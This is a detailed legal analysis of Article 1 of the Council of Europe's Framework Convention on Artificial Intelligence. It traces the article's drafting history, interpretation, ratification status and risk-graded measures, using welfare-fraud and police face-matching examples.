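# The Object and Purpose of the Council of Europe's AI Convention (Article 1)

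## The Convention, the text of Article 1 and the record of its drafting

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence ("the Convention") is a treaty that sets out what states must do to keep AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, all three of which its full title also names. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted it on 17 May 2024. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024 and is number 225 in the organisation's treaty series. The Council of Europe calls it the first legally binding international treaty on AI, but too few states have ratified it for it to bind anyone yet. Article 1 is headed "Object and purpose", a technical term in international law for what a treaty is meant to achieve, which lawyers use to interpret the rest of the treaty.

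The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union. It dates from 1949 and has 46 member states, 27 of which are also in the EU (Rotenberg 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). Every member has signed up to the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights oversees how they implement it. The EU can pass laws that apply directly to companies, whereas the Council of Europe works mostly through treaties, which bind only the states that choose to join them.

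The Council of Europe's mandate is human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which limits what its AI treaty can be about. In the explanatory report issued with the treaty (Council of Europe, 2024), the drafters wrote that they did not intend to regulate AI technology as such, or every aspect of its use. They confined the object and purpose to questions within the mandate and left the economic and market side of AI without express rules.

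### Why a framework convention

A framework convention is a treaty that sets broad principles and leaves each state wide discretion over how to carry them out. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, went through the Council of Europe's full list of treaties and found that framework conventions are the exception. An ordinary convention has more concrete obligations and can give rights to individuals or companies. She compares the AI Convention with Convention 108+, the organisation's modernised data protection treaty. Article 9 of Convention 108+ lists people's rights over the processing of their own data, and the AI Convention contains no similar provision.

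The idea of a framework convention came from the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), which the Committee of Ministers had asked to find out whether an AI treaty was feasible. CAHAI proposed it as one option in its feasibility study of December 2020, reasoning that detailed legal obligations for AI systems might be premature, that states would be more willing to bind themselves to a looser text, and that rigid rules might get in the way of innovation.

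Two of these reasons are about the technology, which was changing too fast for anyone to write good detailed rules. The other is about diplomacy, and it has a drawback, since states may find a treaty easy to join because it requires little of them. The drafters did leave room for stricter rules later. In the preamble they recognised the treaty's "framework character" and noted that further instruments may supplement it on specific issues.

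### The three paragraphs of Article 1

Under paragraph 1 of Article 1, the Convention's provisions "aim to ensure" that activities within the lifecycle of AI systems are "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law" (Council of Europe, 2024). These activities are everything anyone does with a system from its design to its retirement. Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took that definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which had revised it in November 2023.

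Read on its own, paragraph 1 does not require states to do anything, because its grammatical subject is "the provisions of this Convention" and its verb is "aim".

The duties begin in paragraph 2. Each Party (a state, or the EU, that has agreed to be bound and for which the Convention is in force) "shall adopt or maintain" appropriate measures to carry out the treaty, whether through legislation, administrative action or some other means. "Maintain" means that a Party whose existing laws already meet an obligation can keep them. The measures must be "graduated and differentiated as may be necessary", depending on how severe and how probable the harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law would be. They can be specific to AI or "horizontal", meaning that they apply whatever technology is in use. A Party could therefore carry out a good part of the Convention through laws such as data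 protection or anti-discrimination law, without passing one specifically on AI.

Paragraph 3 establishes a follow-up mechanism and provides for international co-operation to make sure that the Parties carry out the Convention. Later chapters give the details. The mechanism is a Conference of the Parties, made up of their official representatives.

In the explanatory report, the drafters place the object and purpose in paragraphs 1 and 2 together, while Stoyanova finds it in paragraph 1 alone. The difference could matter because, if grading measures by risk is part of the treaty's purpose, a state could argue for reading every later obligation in that light and for doing less where it thinks the risk is low. The narrower reading looks better supported. In the same sentence that refers to both paragraphs, the drafters describe the object and purpose only as the aim of full consistency from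 paragraph 1.

### From CAHAI to the final text

In May 2019, the Committee of Ministers, meeting in Helsinki, called for an examination of a possible legal framework for AI that would draw on the organisation's human rights, democracy and rule-of-law standards. It set up CAHAI that September. After the feasibility study, CAHAI adopted a final paper in December 2021 on the possible elements of such a framework. The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) replaced CAHAI in 2022 to negotiate the treaty. The ministers instructed it to write a framework convention that was "conducive to innovation" and consisted notably of "general common principles".

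The negotiators inherited the three values in paragraph 1, which had been in the terms of reference since 2019, and the framework form. They still had to settle the wording around the values, and both paragraph 1 and paragraph 2 changed during the negotiations.

CAI worked through five main texts:

- the Zero Draft, June 2022
- the Revised Zero Draft, January 2023
- the Consolidated Working Draft, July 2023
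- the second-reading draft, December 2023
- the final draft, March 2024

All 46 Council of Europe member states took part in the negotiations, as did eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and its delegation included people from the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency and the European Data Protection Supervisor. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers, alongside organisations such as the OECD and UNESCO.

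Despite the number of participants, there is no detailed public record of what each of them wanted. CAI held ten plenary sessions, and according to Stoyanova the public documents from them contain nothing about the positions of individual states. The drafting group's sessions were confidential. In June 2023 CAI asked its secretariat to arrange a series of informal drafting-group meetings, to run until December, on the issues still open. The Consolidated Working Draft and the second-reading draft both date from those months, so some of the hardest bargaining probably took place in the meetings least visible to outsiders.

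Two kinds of evidence are left. CAI published four drafts during the negotiations, so readers can compare the wording from one stage to the next. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, published a leaked compilation of comments on the Zero Draft, dated September 2022, which contains the positions of some states. The compilation covers only this first draft, not the year and a half of negotiation that followed.

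The preamble to the Revised Zero Draft coupled respect for human rights with "taking into due account various economic, security and other interests" in AI. It also described the new treaty as complementing existing human rights conventions and filling legal gaps. Neither passage is in the adopted preamble. Some delegations may have objected to weighing human rights against economic interests, or someone may have thought the sentence was too long. The public record contains no reason for either deletion, or for most changes to the treaty's wording, including those in Article 1, so any motive suggested for them is a guess.

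### How to read the treaty

Article 31 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the main rule for interpreting treaties. An interpreter reads a treaty's terms in good faith and gives them their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble. The interpreter also takes into account other rules of international law that apply between the parties.

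This is why a general statement like Article 1(1) matters in practice even though it imposes no obligation itself. When a later article is vague, as many are in a framework convention, a lawyer can argue for the reading that best serves full consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stoyanova also concludes that human rights law is an integral part of interpreting the Convention.

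She would also count EU law among the other relevant rules, in particular the EU AI Act, the 2024 regulation that places duties directly on providers and users of AI systems. This is harder to accept for the treaty as a whole, because the Act, though binding inside the EU, is not law between the EU and, say, Japan. A Japanese court would have little reason to use it to interpret the Convention.

Article 32 of the Vienna Convention treats a treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances of its conclusion as supplementary means of interpretation. An interpreter may use them to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, or to settle the meaning when Article 31 leaves it ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. Stoyanova classes the published drafts as preparatory work and CAHAI's feasibility study as part of the circumstances of conclusion. A draft can therefore support an argument about what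 the final words mean, but it can't override them.

The status of the explanatory report is less clear. It is by far the fullest guide to the drafters' intentions, and Stoyanova treats it as an important source, as lawyers do with the explanatory reports to other Council of Europe treaties. But its opening paragraphs include a disclaimer that it is not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention, although it may help readers understand the text.

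The disclaimer matters when the report and the treaty differ. In the report's commentary on the preamble, the drafters describe the Convention's "basic aim" as harnessing AI's potential for prosperity and well-being in a responsible way that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's web page on the treaty gives the aim in Article 1's own terms but adds "while being conducive to technological progress and innovation", which is not in the article. A government defending light regulation could fairly cite the preamble, which mentions "responsible innovation" and counts as context. Its argument would be weaker if it claimed that innovation is part of the object and purpose, since Article 1, which bears that title, does not mention it.

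The work of the Conference of the Parties should in time be a better guide than any of these. Once the Convention is in force, the Conference will examine how far states are implementing it, and Stoyanova expects this work to help with interpretation too.

### Signatures and ratifications

Signing a treaty like this one shows support and an intention to join. Ratification is the later step by which a state agrees to be bound. The Convention enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states.

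The Convention has two ratifications. The EU ratified first, on 15 May 2026, at a ministerial session in Chișinău, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. On 28 October, Bosnia and Herzegovina became the first member state to ratify, according to *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026), the monthly list from the Council of Europe's Treaty Office. The November list has no new entry for the Convention, so it was not in force as of late November 2026. Stoyanova's 2025 article reports no ratifications and is out of date on this point.

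The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The Convention needs three more ratifications to enter into force, at least two of them from member states.

Albania's signature in June 2026 brought the number of signatories to 21, according to the Council of Europe (2026). Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, in the Dutch government's treaty database, lists them by name: fifteen Council of Europe member states, the EU, and five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay). Rotenberg counted 37 signatories in January 2025, but he counted the EU's signature as 27.

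None of those 27 countries has signed in its own name. Unless some of them or other new states sign, the missing member-state ratifications must come from the fourteen other member states on the list, which include the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. CAHAI had expected a framework convention to make states more willing to commit. Two ratifications in a little over two years give little support for that expectation, although a stricter treaty might have attracted even fewer, and the United States and Japan might never have signed it.

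## Paragraph 1: full consistency with human rights, democracy and the rule of law

Paragraph 1 is a single sentence. Three of its phrases leave room for argument: "aim to ensure", "activities within the lifecycle" and "fully consistent". So do human rights, democracy and the rule of law, because the treaty defines none of them. The successive drafts show which words the negotiators kept and which they changed:

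- The Council of Europe's *LFG Subworking Group 1*, an undated first draft from a CAHAI working group, has as its purpose a legal framework under which the design, development and use of AI "guarantees full respect" for human rights and fundamental freedoms, democracy and the rule of law.
- In the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the guarantee has become a set of principles and rules "aimed at ensuring" that the "design, development and application" of AI systems is "fully consistent" with the three values.
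- The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) has nearly the same sentence, but with "rights" next to the principles and rules.
- In the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from July of that year, "principles and obligations" replace the principles, rules and rights, and human dignity and individual autonomy stand ahead of human rights.
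- The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from December, no longer mentions dignity and autonomy in Article 1, and paragraph 1 has its final wording.

Changing the guarantee to an aim probably weakened the text only slightly, since CAHAI's sentence was also a statement of purpose. The removal of "rights" from Article 1 in July 2023 matters more. Stoyanova found that the same draft removed most of the specific rights that earlier texts gave to people affected by AI, including a right to have a human review a decision. Without those rights, keeping the word in Article 1 would have been hard to justify.

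### An aim in Article 1, a duty in Article 4

Article 4 of the Convention contains the human rights duty that matches the aim of paragraph 1. Each Party must adopt or maintain measures to ensure that AI activities are "consistent with obligations to protect human rights" under applicable international law and its own domestic law.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report describes this as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means". Under an obligation of means, a state complies by making a proper effort, even if the effort fails. Under an obligation of result, it can choose its own methods but has to reach the outcome.

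It is unclear what result the duty requires. Stoyanova argues that it can't be the prevention of harm, because some harm will happen whatever a state does, and harm alone does not put a state in breach of human rights law. A breach also depends on whether the state knew or should have known about the risk, whether its measures could have made a difference, and whether it was reasonable to expect those measures. She accepts the label if the result is only that states regulate AI, but finds it unhelpful because each state still decides how to regulate. She infers that the drafters were unsure how demanding the duty should be, or could not agree.

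One reading avoids part of this criticism. The drafters begin the same passage with states' duty to bring their domestic law into line with their international obligations. If that conformity is the result Article 4 requires, a Party breaches the article by keeping a law that permits unlawful uses of AI, and a single malfunction is not enough for a breach. This reading makes the duty workable, but the duty's content still has to come from human rights law outside the treaty.

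Article 1 treats human rights, democracy and the rule of law alike, but the Convention's duty on democracy and the rule of law is weaker than its duty on human rights. Article 5 requires measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions and processes, and measures that "seek to protect" a Party's democratic processes. A state could comply by making a serious attempt.

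### Activities within the lifecycle

In the explanatory report, the drafters give eight examples of activities within the lifecycle:

1. planning and design
2. data collection and processing
3. development, including building models and fine-tuning existing ones
4. testing, verification and validation
5. supplying the system or making it available
6. deployment
7. operation and monitoring
8. retirement

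The drafters deliberately left the list open because the relevant activities depend on the technology and will change. The stages need not occur in order, and they may restart when someone substantially changes the system or its intended use.

The drafters explain that they do not use "within" as a technical term and that it does not limit the concept of the lifecycle. A company that only collects and labels data, for instance, could not rely on the word to argue that its work comes before the lifecycle.

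Türkiye had pressed for broad coverage in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which Statewatch published. It wanted the treaty to use the term "lifecycle", name each phase and include the collection and labelling of data. It gave the example of a system that writes crime reports. If most of the data comes from areas where minorities live, the reports will seem to show that minorities commit most of the crime, even if the later stages go well. Türkiye also warned that people can keep training and altering a model after it is decommissioned, which makes it hard to say where a lifecycle ends.

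The final text uses the term, and the drafters include data collection among their examples, although nothing in the public record connects either choice to Türkiye's comments. The treaty itself does not name the phases. The drafters' remark about stages starting again would probably cover someone who takes a retired model and adapts it for a new use. Article 3 narrows this broad coverage by excluding national defence, national security and some research.

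### Where dignity and autonomy went

Only one published draft of Article 1, from July 2023, included human dignity and individual autonomy. An asterisk beside the article marks it as a proposal by CAI's chair that the committee had not yet discussed. The states had therefore not accepted the references to dignity and autonomy before they were dropped in December.

Both values now have their own article, Article 7, which requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures to respect them. The preamble also mentions that certain AI activities may undermine them. In the explanatory report, the drafters say that AI should not reduce people to "mere data points" and describe autonomy as people's capacity to make their own choices, including having control over how AI affects their lives.

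Moving dignity from Article 1 to Article 7 means that a lawyer arguing about another article can no longer cite it as an express part of the Convention's object and purpose. But Article 7 imposes a duty, which a phrase in Article 1 would not have done. Dignity also still enters Article 1 indirectly through the term "human rights", because the drafters treat dignity as the basis of those rights.

### Balancing, precaution and the word "fully"

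In the preamble to the Zero Draft, CAI's chair proposed "a proper balance" between respect for human rights and "various economic, security and other interests". In the leaked compilation, Sweden asked what this balance meant and suggested it might mean that human rights should rank above the other interests for the purposes of this treaty.

The International Commission of Jurists, a non-governmental organisation, objected to the passage outright, arguing that it wrongly set human rights against security and the economy. It asked for the passage to be deleted or rewritten. Its proposed rewrite still accepted the restrictions that human rights treaties already allow, including for public order and national security. The wording had been softened by January 2023 and was removed by July.

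According to the explanatory report, each Party may still decide how to balance competing interests when it chooses its measures, provided that it protects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Sweden's reading fits this quite well, though the treaty contains no express ranking of the kind Sweden suggested.

The civil society group ALLAI wanted to strengthen Article 1 by adding the sentence "The Convention is underpinned by the precautionary principle." Under this principle, regulators should act against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved that it will occur. The CAHAI working group had already put "principle of precaution" in the heading of an article on preventing harm. Neither Article 1 nor the preamble now mentions the principle. Paragraph 2 grades measures by the severity and probability of harm. This gives less guidance when nobody can estimate the probability, which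 is when a precautionary principle would matter most.

The word "fully" stayed in Article 1 through all these changes but disappeared from the duty on human rights. The January 2023 draft required certain uses of AI by public authorities to be "fully compatible" with human rights obligations. By July the matching duty said only "compatible", and the adopted Article 4 says "consistent".

The English text uses the same adjective in Articles 1 and 4, but the French in the Council of Europe's bilingual text has "pleinement compatibles" in Article 1 and "cohérentes" in Article 4. Council of Europe treaties are usually authentic in both languages. If this one is, Article 33 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties presumes that the terms have the same meaning in each version, and requires interpreters to reconcile any remaining difference in the light of the treaty's object and purpose,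 which Article 1 sets out. The sensible common meaning is that AI activities must not conflict with human rights obligations.

The word "fully" does not create an extra duty for human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Lawyers generally presume that each word in a treaty has some effect, and the absence of "fully" from Article 4 could suggest that the duty there is less strict than the aim in Article 1. This is unconvincing for human rights, because a use of AI that violates a right is inconsistent with it, and one that restricts a right within the limits the law allows is already fully consistent with it. "Fully" may matter more for democracy and the rule of law, which a practice can erode gradually without breaking any particular rule. In those cases, the word supports an argument against tolerating small amounts of damage.

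### Existing human rights, and no new ones

The Council of Europe's drafters wrote that the treaty applies each Party's existing human rights obligations to AI, and that no provision is "intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". Chapters II to VI do create other binding obligations, which are meant to help Parties carry out their existing ones on human rights.

These obligations vary from Party to Party. The explanatory report lists 25 instruments, including United Nations, European and inter-American treaties, to which the negotiating states "may be" parties. Listing a treaty does not make it binding. A Party's domestic law also counts, but the drafters added that a Party cannot use it to excuse a failure to meet an international obligation.

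Under Article 21, nobody may interpret the Convention as limiting rights that a Party's own laws or its other treaties guarantee. A government therefore can't cite the Convention to justify giving people less protection than those laws and treaties require.

### Democracy and the rule of law

Treaties set out human rights, but the explanatory report acknowledges that there is no commonly agreed definition of "democratic institutions and processes". It refers instead to features "common to all democratic countries", which is circular because a reader must already know which countries are democratic to identify what they have in common.

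Their list of things that AI could put at risk is more useful. It includes:

- the separation of powers, and checks and balances between the branches of government
- where it applies, a balanced distribution of power between levels of government
- political pluralism, including independent media and fair access to public debate
- free and fair elections and other forms of participation
- majority rule with respect for political minorities
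- the rule of law, access to justice and judicial independence

The drafters describe the rule of law as generally covering legality, legal certainty and non-arbitrariness. This means that public bodies must have a legal basis for their actions, people must be able to find out the rules in advance, and officials must not decide on a whim. An AI system that refuses permits for reasons nobody can identify would raise a problem of arbitrariness even if most of its refusals were correct.

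The list is a suggestion, however. Parties "may wish to focus" on these risks, and the drafters also refer to each Party's own framework for protecting democratic institutions. The treaty would not settle a disagreement between two Parties about whether an AI-written campaign of political messages threatens democracy.

The drafters write in the commentary that democracy assumes people have agency (the capacity to form an opinion and act on it) and influence over decisions made on their behalf. This passage can be traced to the 2022 compilation, where the Council of Europe's committee on democracy and governance used almost the same words. That view of democracy helps to explain why Article 5 protects people's ability to form opinions freely as well as the electoral process.

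### The same benefit-fraud system in two states

Suppose welfare agencies in two states, both Parties to the Convention, use identical software that combines tax, housing and employment records, scores each claimant for the likelihood of fraud, and stops payments to those with high scores while officials investigate. The drafters name the distribution of welfare benefits as one of the uses that could do harm. Article 4 requires each state's use of the software to be consistent with that state's human rights obligations.

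The first state has ratified the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 8 protects private life, and the state may interfere with it only if the interference has a legal basis and is necessary in a democratic society for a legitimate aim. In 2020 the District Court of The Hague held that the Dutch law behind SyRI, a similar system used to detect welfare fraud, violated Article 8. Stoyanova cites this judgment as an example of how data protection principles such as transparency and purpose limitation can help in interpreting the article. If the state has also ratified the first protocol, as nearly all members have, a claimant can argue that stopping the benefit interferes with property. A claimant who loses in the national courts can apply to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state.

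The second state is outside Europe and cannot join the European Convention, which is open only to Council of Europe members and the EU. Non-European states have ratified different treaties, so suppose this state's only human rights treaty is the United Nations' International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR). Article 17 of the ICCPR prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, interprets this to mean that interference must be reasonable, so a court could well reach the same conclusion as the Dutch court. The ICCPR also broadly bans discrimination, including in welfare law.

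The ICCPR also contains no right to property, so the claimant has a weaker case over the money itself. The claimant has no international court to apply to. The Human Rights Committee can hear the complaint only if the state has accepted that procedure, and its conclusions do not bind states in the way that a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights does. The second state's constitution might make up for these differences, since domestic law counts under Article 4.

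Stopping the payments could therefore be inconsistent with human rights in the first state and lawful in the second, although both have accepted the same sentence about full consistency. This difference arises because the drafters chose to rely on existing obligations, and states outside Europe might have refused to join on any other terms. But it fits poorly with the preamble, where the Parties call for "a globally applicable legal framework", because the standard they share in wording is partly national and regional in substance.

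### Did the Convention fill the gaps it was meant to fill?

CAHAI's feasibility study found four gaps in existing law. According to Stoyanova, the first was that human rights are too general to apply easily to AI, so their requirements needed to be spelled out. One example she gives is specifying that the right to a fair trial includes a right to challenge evidence obtained with the help of AI. The second was the absence of binding principles written for AI. The other two concerned harm to society as a whole and the lack of common international rules.

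Her main objection is that the Convention leaves the first gap open. Article 4 requires states to respect their human rights obligations but doesn't specify what those obligations mean for AI, so if existing law was too vague, Article 4 doesn't make it clearer.

The early drafts went further. Under the Zero Draft, the welfare agency in the example would have needed an appropriate legal basis for its system and would have had to consider beforehand whether using it was necessary and proportionate. Claimants would have had a right to human review. Stoyanova reads the requirement for a legal basis as presupposing that any public use of AI interferes with human rights. In January 2023 the duty covered only systems "substantially informing" a public authority's decisions, so an agency could argue that its staff made the decision. By July the drafters had removed the provision.

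Stoyanova argues that the treaty can still help courts work out what human rights require, through the principles in Chapter III, which addresses the second gap. These principles include dignity and autonomy, transparency, accountability and non-discrimination. The European Court of Human Rights regularly uses other Council of Europe treaties to interpret the European Convention. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the Court had not yet given a judgment on harm from AI systems, and the closest cases concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition. She suggests that judges in a future case might use dignity and autonomy to find a right, in some contexts, not to be subject to an AI system's decision.

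This is a plausible account of how European human rights law develops, but it has two weaknesses. First, the drafters assumed that detailed human rights law would give content to the treaty's general principles, while Stoyanova expects the reverse. Both can happen over time, but until a court decides the first cases, each body of law depends on the other for detail. Second, her argument works best for states under the Strasbourg court. In the second state of the example, development would depend on domestic judges, who may not be used to applying treaties this way.

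The objection does not apply to the whole treaty, because the Convention is more specific about how people can challenge an AI decision than about when the decision violates their rights. For AI systems that could significantly affect human rights, Article 14 requires Parties to have measures ensuring that affected people can get enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially informed, and that they can complain to an authority. The article ties the remedies themselves to each Party's existing international obligations, but the claimant whose benefits stopped could still get this information and complain in either state.

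## Paragraph 2: measures graded by the severity and probability of harm

Paragraph 2 requires each Party to have measures that give effect to the Convention and to grade them by the severity and probability of harm. Both requirements use the word "shall", but most of the remaining wording leaves states room to choose.

- **"Adopt or maintain"** puts existing measures on the same footing as new ones. In the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters write that either "may be equally sufficient".
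- **"Legislative, administrative or other"** means that a Party need not pass a law. The drafters add that administrative measures can satisfy any duty in the treaty to adopt or maintain "measures".
- **"Appropriate"** leaves the choice of measure open, but probably not completely. Article 16(4), on bans, applies where a Party "considers" a use of AI unacceptable, and paragraph 2 has no such wording. Other Parties could therefore argue that a measure is inadequate whatever its author thinks of it. The drafters' phrase in the explanatory report, "as each Party deems appropriate", is more generous to governments, but the report is not authoritative.
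- **"As may be necessary"** qualifies the grading. The French in the Council of Europe's bilingual text has "si nécessaire" ("if necessary"), which makes the grading itself sound optional.

The difference between the two language versions probably matters little. Under either, a Party would have trouble defending identical rules for a spam filter and a system that recommends prison sentences. Some laws, such as a ban on racial discrimination, need no grading and can apply in full to every system.

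Paragraph 2 grades the measures without changing the underlying rights. A low probability of harm can justify lighter checks on a system, but a Party can't use it to excuse a human rights violation that has already happened.

### From assessing risks to choosing measures

The drafters justify this flexibility by the diversity of the Parties' legal systems and the very wide range of uses of AI. They then describe a rough order of work that starts with assessing the risks in a given context, a step they call "crucial".

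If a police force wants software that compares faces in camera footage with photographs of suspects, the government would ask how often the software picks the wrong person and what happens to that person next. The drafters also want Parties to consider "power asymmetries", so the government should ask whether the mistakes mostly affect people with little power to complain. The same software used to unlock a phone would need a different assessment.

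The state in the example next compares the risks with its existing law, which may already include rules on arrest, evidence and police databases. It can keep these rules, simplify or clarify them, enforce them better, or make it easier for people to get a remedy. It can also add new measures, which the drafters define very broadly to include legislation, technical standards, industry agreements on self-regulation, non-binding guidance, internal circulars and court judgments. A data protection law, a circular telling officers to check every match by eye and some case law on unlawful arrest might together be enough.

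The data protection law in this example is a horizontal measure. Horizontal laws don't go out of date each time the technology changes, and a job applicant who suffers discrimination has the same claim against a program's decision as against a manager's. But many of these laws rely on victims to complain, which they can't do if they don't know the system exists.

Paragraph 2 does not mention an assessment. It does imply one, since nobody can grade measures by severity and probability without estimating both.

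### How the risk levels and bans disappeared

The first draft was stricter and more detailed. The Council of Europe's Zero Draft of June 2022 required each Party to adopt a method for identifying AI systems that pose "significant levels of risk", using "clear, concrete and objective criteria". Its next three articles set out what had to follow:

- Article 12 dealt with significant risk. Parties had to make providers and users of such systems take "all necessary preventive and mitigating measures" and keep records.
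- Article 13 dealt with unacceptable risk. Parties had to make a ban or moratorium (a temporary halt) legally possible, as a last resort when nothing else would reduce the risk.
- Article 14 banned some practices outright. Public authorities could not use biometrics, such as face scans, to identify or categorise people or infer their emotions. The article also banned social scoring that decides access to essential services and leads to unfair treatment, and any other use by public authorities that is incompatible with the core values of democratic societies.

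All three levels were gone by January 2023. Stoyanova notes that the reasons cannot be documented, because the negotiations were confidential. The general duty and the clause on bans changed as follows:

| Text | General duty on each Party | Bans |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Take "the necessary measures in its domestic legislation" | Some practices banned outright; a ban possible for any system that poses an unacceptable risk |
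| January 2023 | The same | A ban possible where the national authority considers it appropriate and necessary |
| July 2023 | "Maintain and take" graduated measures "in its domestic legal system" | Mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or other measures |
| December 2023 | "Adopt or maintain" graduated "legislative, administrative or other measures" | The same as in July, but still in square brackets |
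| Final text | The same as in December | A duty to assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other measures |

The grading first appears in the Council of Europe's draft of July 2023, in a separate Article 2 headed "Risk-based approach". Like Article 1 in that draft, it was the chair's proposal. Its wording, "maintain and take", read literally, required every Party to adopt new measures as well as keep its existing ones. By the December 2023 draft, the negotiators had moved the rule into Article 1, replaced "and" with "or", and dropped the heading. The phrase "risk-based approach" does not appear in the final treaty, although it is still the usual name for what paragraph 2 describes.

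The clause on bans became weaker in stages. The Council of Europe's draft of January 2023 required Parties only to provide for the possibility of a ban, and the final Article 16(4) requires them only to assess whether they need one. This duty applies only to uses that a Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The drafters add that any ban should include a review procedure, so that a government can lift it once the risk has fallen enough.

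Article 16(4) has some force when read with the rest of the treaty, though it looks almost circular. A government that has officially found a use of AI incompatible with human rights would struggle to justify doing nothing about it, given its human rights duty under Article 4. A reluctant government would more likely never make the finding.

### What states wrote about the first draft

The Council of Europe's leaked compilation of September 2022 contains comments on the Zero Draft from seven member states and Japan. Türkiye wanted more detail. It argued that the member states had already debated these questions at length in CAHAI, and that a binding instrument should use the results, especially in the provisions on risk levels and bans.

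Several others wanted less detail, or had doubts. Switzerland asked for "technology neutrality", meaning that the treaty should regulate the harmful effects of AI rather than the technology itself. It also wanted states to be as free as possible to design their national mechanisms. Japan listed the articles on risk assessment, unacceptable risk and banned practices among the provisions that seemed "too ambitious" and of doubtful feasibility. It did not list Article 12, on significant risk.

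Malta complained that the AI instruments then under negotiation were too technology-specific. It agreed that states should regulate social scoring, but objected to rules that restrict the use of AI in an activity rather than the activity itself. The objection is reasonable, because a government that scores its citizens on paper forms does them the same kind of wrong. But scoring a whole population takes far less labour with AI than on paper, which is a reason to treat the harm as more probable when AI is used.

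Sweden asked about the administrative burden of the risk assessments and how the negotiators would settle the list of banned practices. It also asked why Article 12 required "all necessary" measures from providers and users rather than "sufficient" ones. The January 2023 draft uses the word "sufficient".

The final text is much closer to the Swiss, Maltese and Japanese comments than to the Turkish one. The comments don't show why, since they come from only eight of the 57 states that took part. Even Sweden's "sufficient" could be a coincidence, since it is an obvious way to soften "all necessary".

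### Two factors and no formula

An example with invented numbers shows how much paragraph 2 leaves open. Suppose each person the police software checks has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrongly detained, and each person an advertising system handles has a 1 in 10 chance of seeing an advertisement meant for someone else. If each system handles 100,000 people a year, the expected result is 100 wrongful detentions and 10,000 mistargeted advertisements.

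The advertising system is 100 times more likely to cause harm, but the harm from the police software is more severe. A common way to combine the two factors is to multiply them, which requires a number, *w*, for how many times worse a detention is than a stray advertisement. The risk is then 0.001 × *w* for the police software and 0.1 × 1 for the advertising system, and the two are equal when *w* is 100. Most people would put *w* far higher, so the police software comes out as the greater risk.

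The answer is less obvious if the chance of wrongful detention falls to 1 in 10 million. The police software is then the greater risk only if a wrongful detention is more than a million times as bad as a stray advertisement, and reasonable governments could disagree about whether it is.

Article 1 names severity and probability but does not require Parties to multiply them, and it sets no value for *w*. A Party could decide that any risk to liberty outranks any risk of annoyance, regardless of their probabilities. Article 1 also sets no threshold, so a Party that ranks the police software first still has to decide whether 100 wrongful detentions a year warrant a human check, a licence or a ban.

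Only adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law count under paragraph 2. Most stray advertisements have no such impact, so their severity may be zero. An advertisement that reveals someone's pregnancy to their family could have one, and the drafters include targeted advertising among the uses of AI that could do harm.

A formula would also have had problems, because the probabilities are often unknown and *w* is a moral judgement on which dozens of states were unlikely to agree. Without a formula, however, two Parties can grade the same system differently and both claim to comply.

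### What Article 16 and HUDERIA add

Article 16 makes the implied assessment an express duty. Each Party must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, apply repeatedly throughout its lifecycle, and include monitoring and documentation. Two further requirements apply only "where appropriate" and are therefore weaker: considering the views of people whose rights are at stake, and testing systems before their first use and after significant changes.

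The article repeats severity and probability without ranking them. The July 2023 draft also listed the duration and reversibility of harm, which would have helped with the police example, since a night in a cell is easier to put right than a year in prison. Both factors now appear only in the explanatory report, where the drafters also allow assessments to count projected benefits for society. Those benefits could weigh in favour of less strict measures.

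Stoyanova criticises Article 16 for switching between "risks", "adverse impacts" and "actual and potential impacts" without explaining how they differ. This could cause disputes. For example, if police lawfully search someone because software correctly matched them, the software has affected that person's privacy without violating any right, and the article does not make clear whether this counts as an adverse impact.

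According to the explanatory report, the purpose of Article 16 is "a uniform approach" to assessing risk. But the drafters also let each Party choose its own method and create its own risk categories. A Party may limit assessments by companies and agencies to categories of system that it has defined in advance. This brings back the risk classes that the negotiators deleted, but with each state defining its own.

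The closest thing to a common method is HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's procedure for assessing how an AI system could affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The assessor analyses the system's context, consults affected people, assesses the possible impacts and plans how to reduce them. The assessor judges each impact by its seriousness, the number of people it reaches, whether it can be reversed and how probable it is. This is more guidance than Article 1 gives, but the assessor still has to decide how to weigh these factors.

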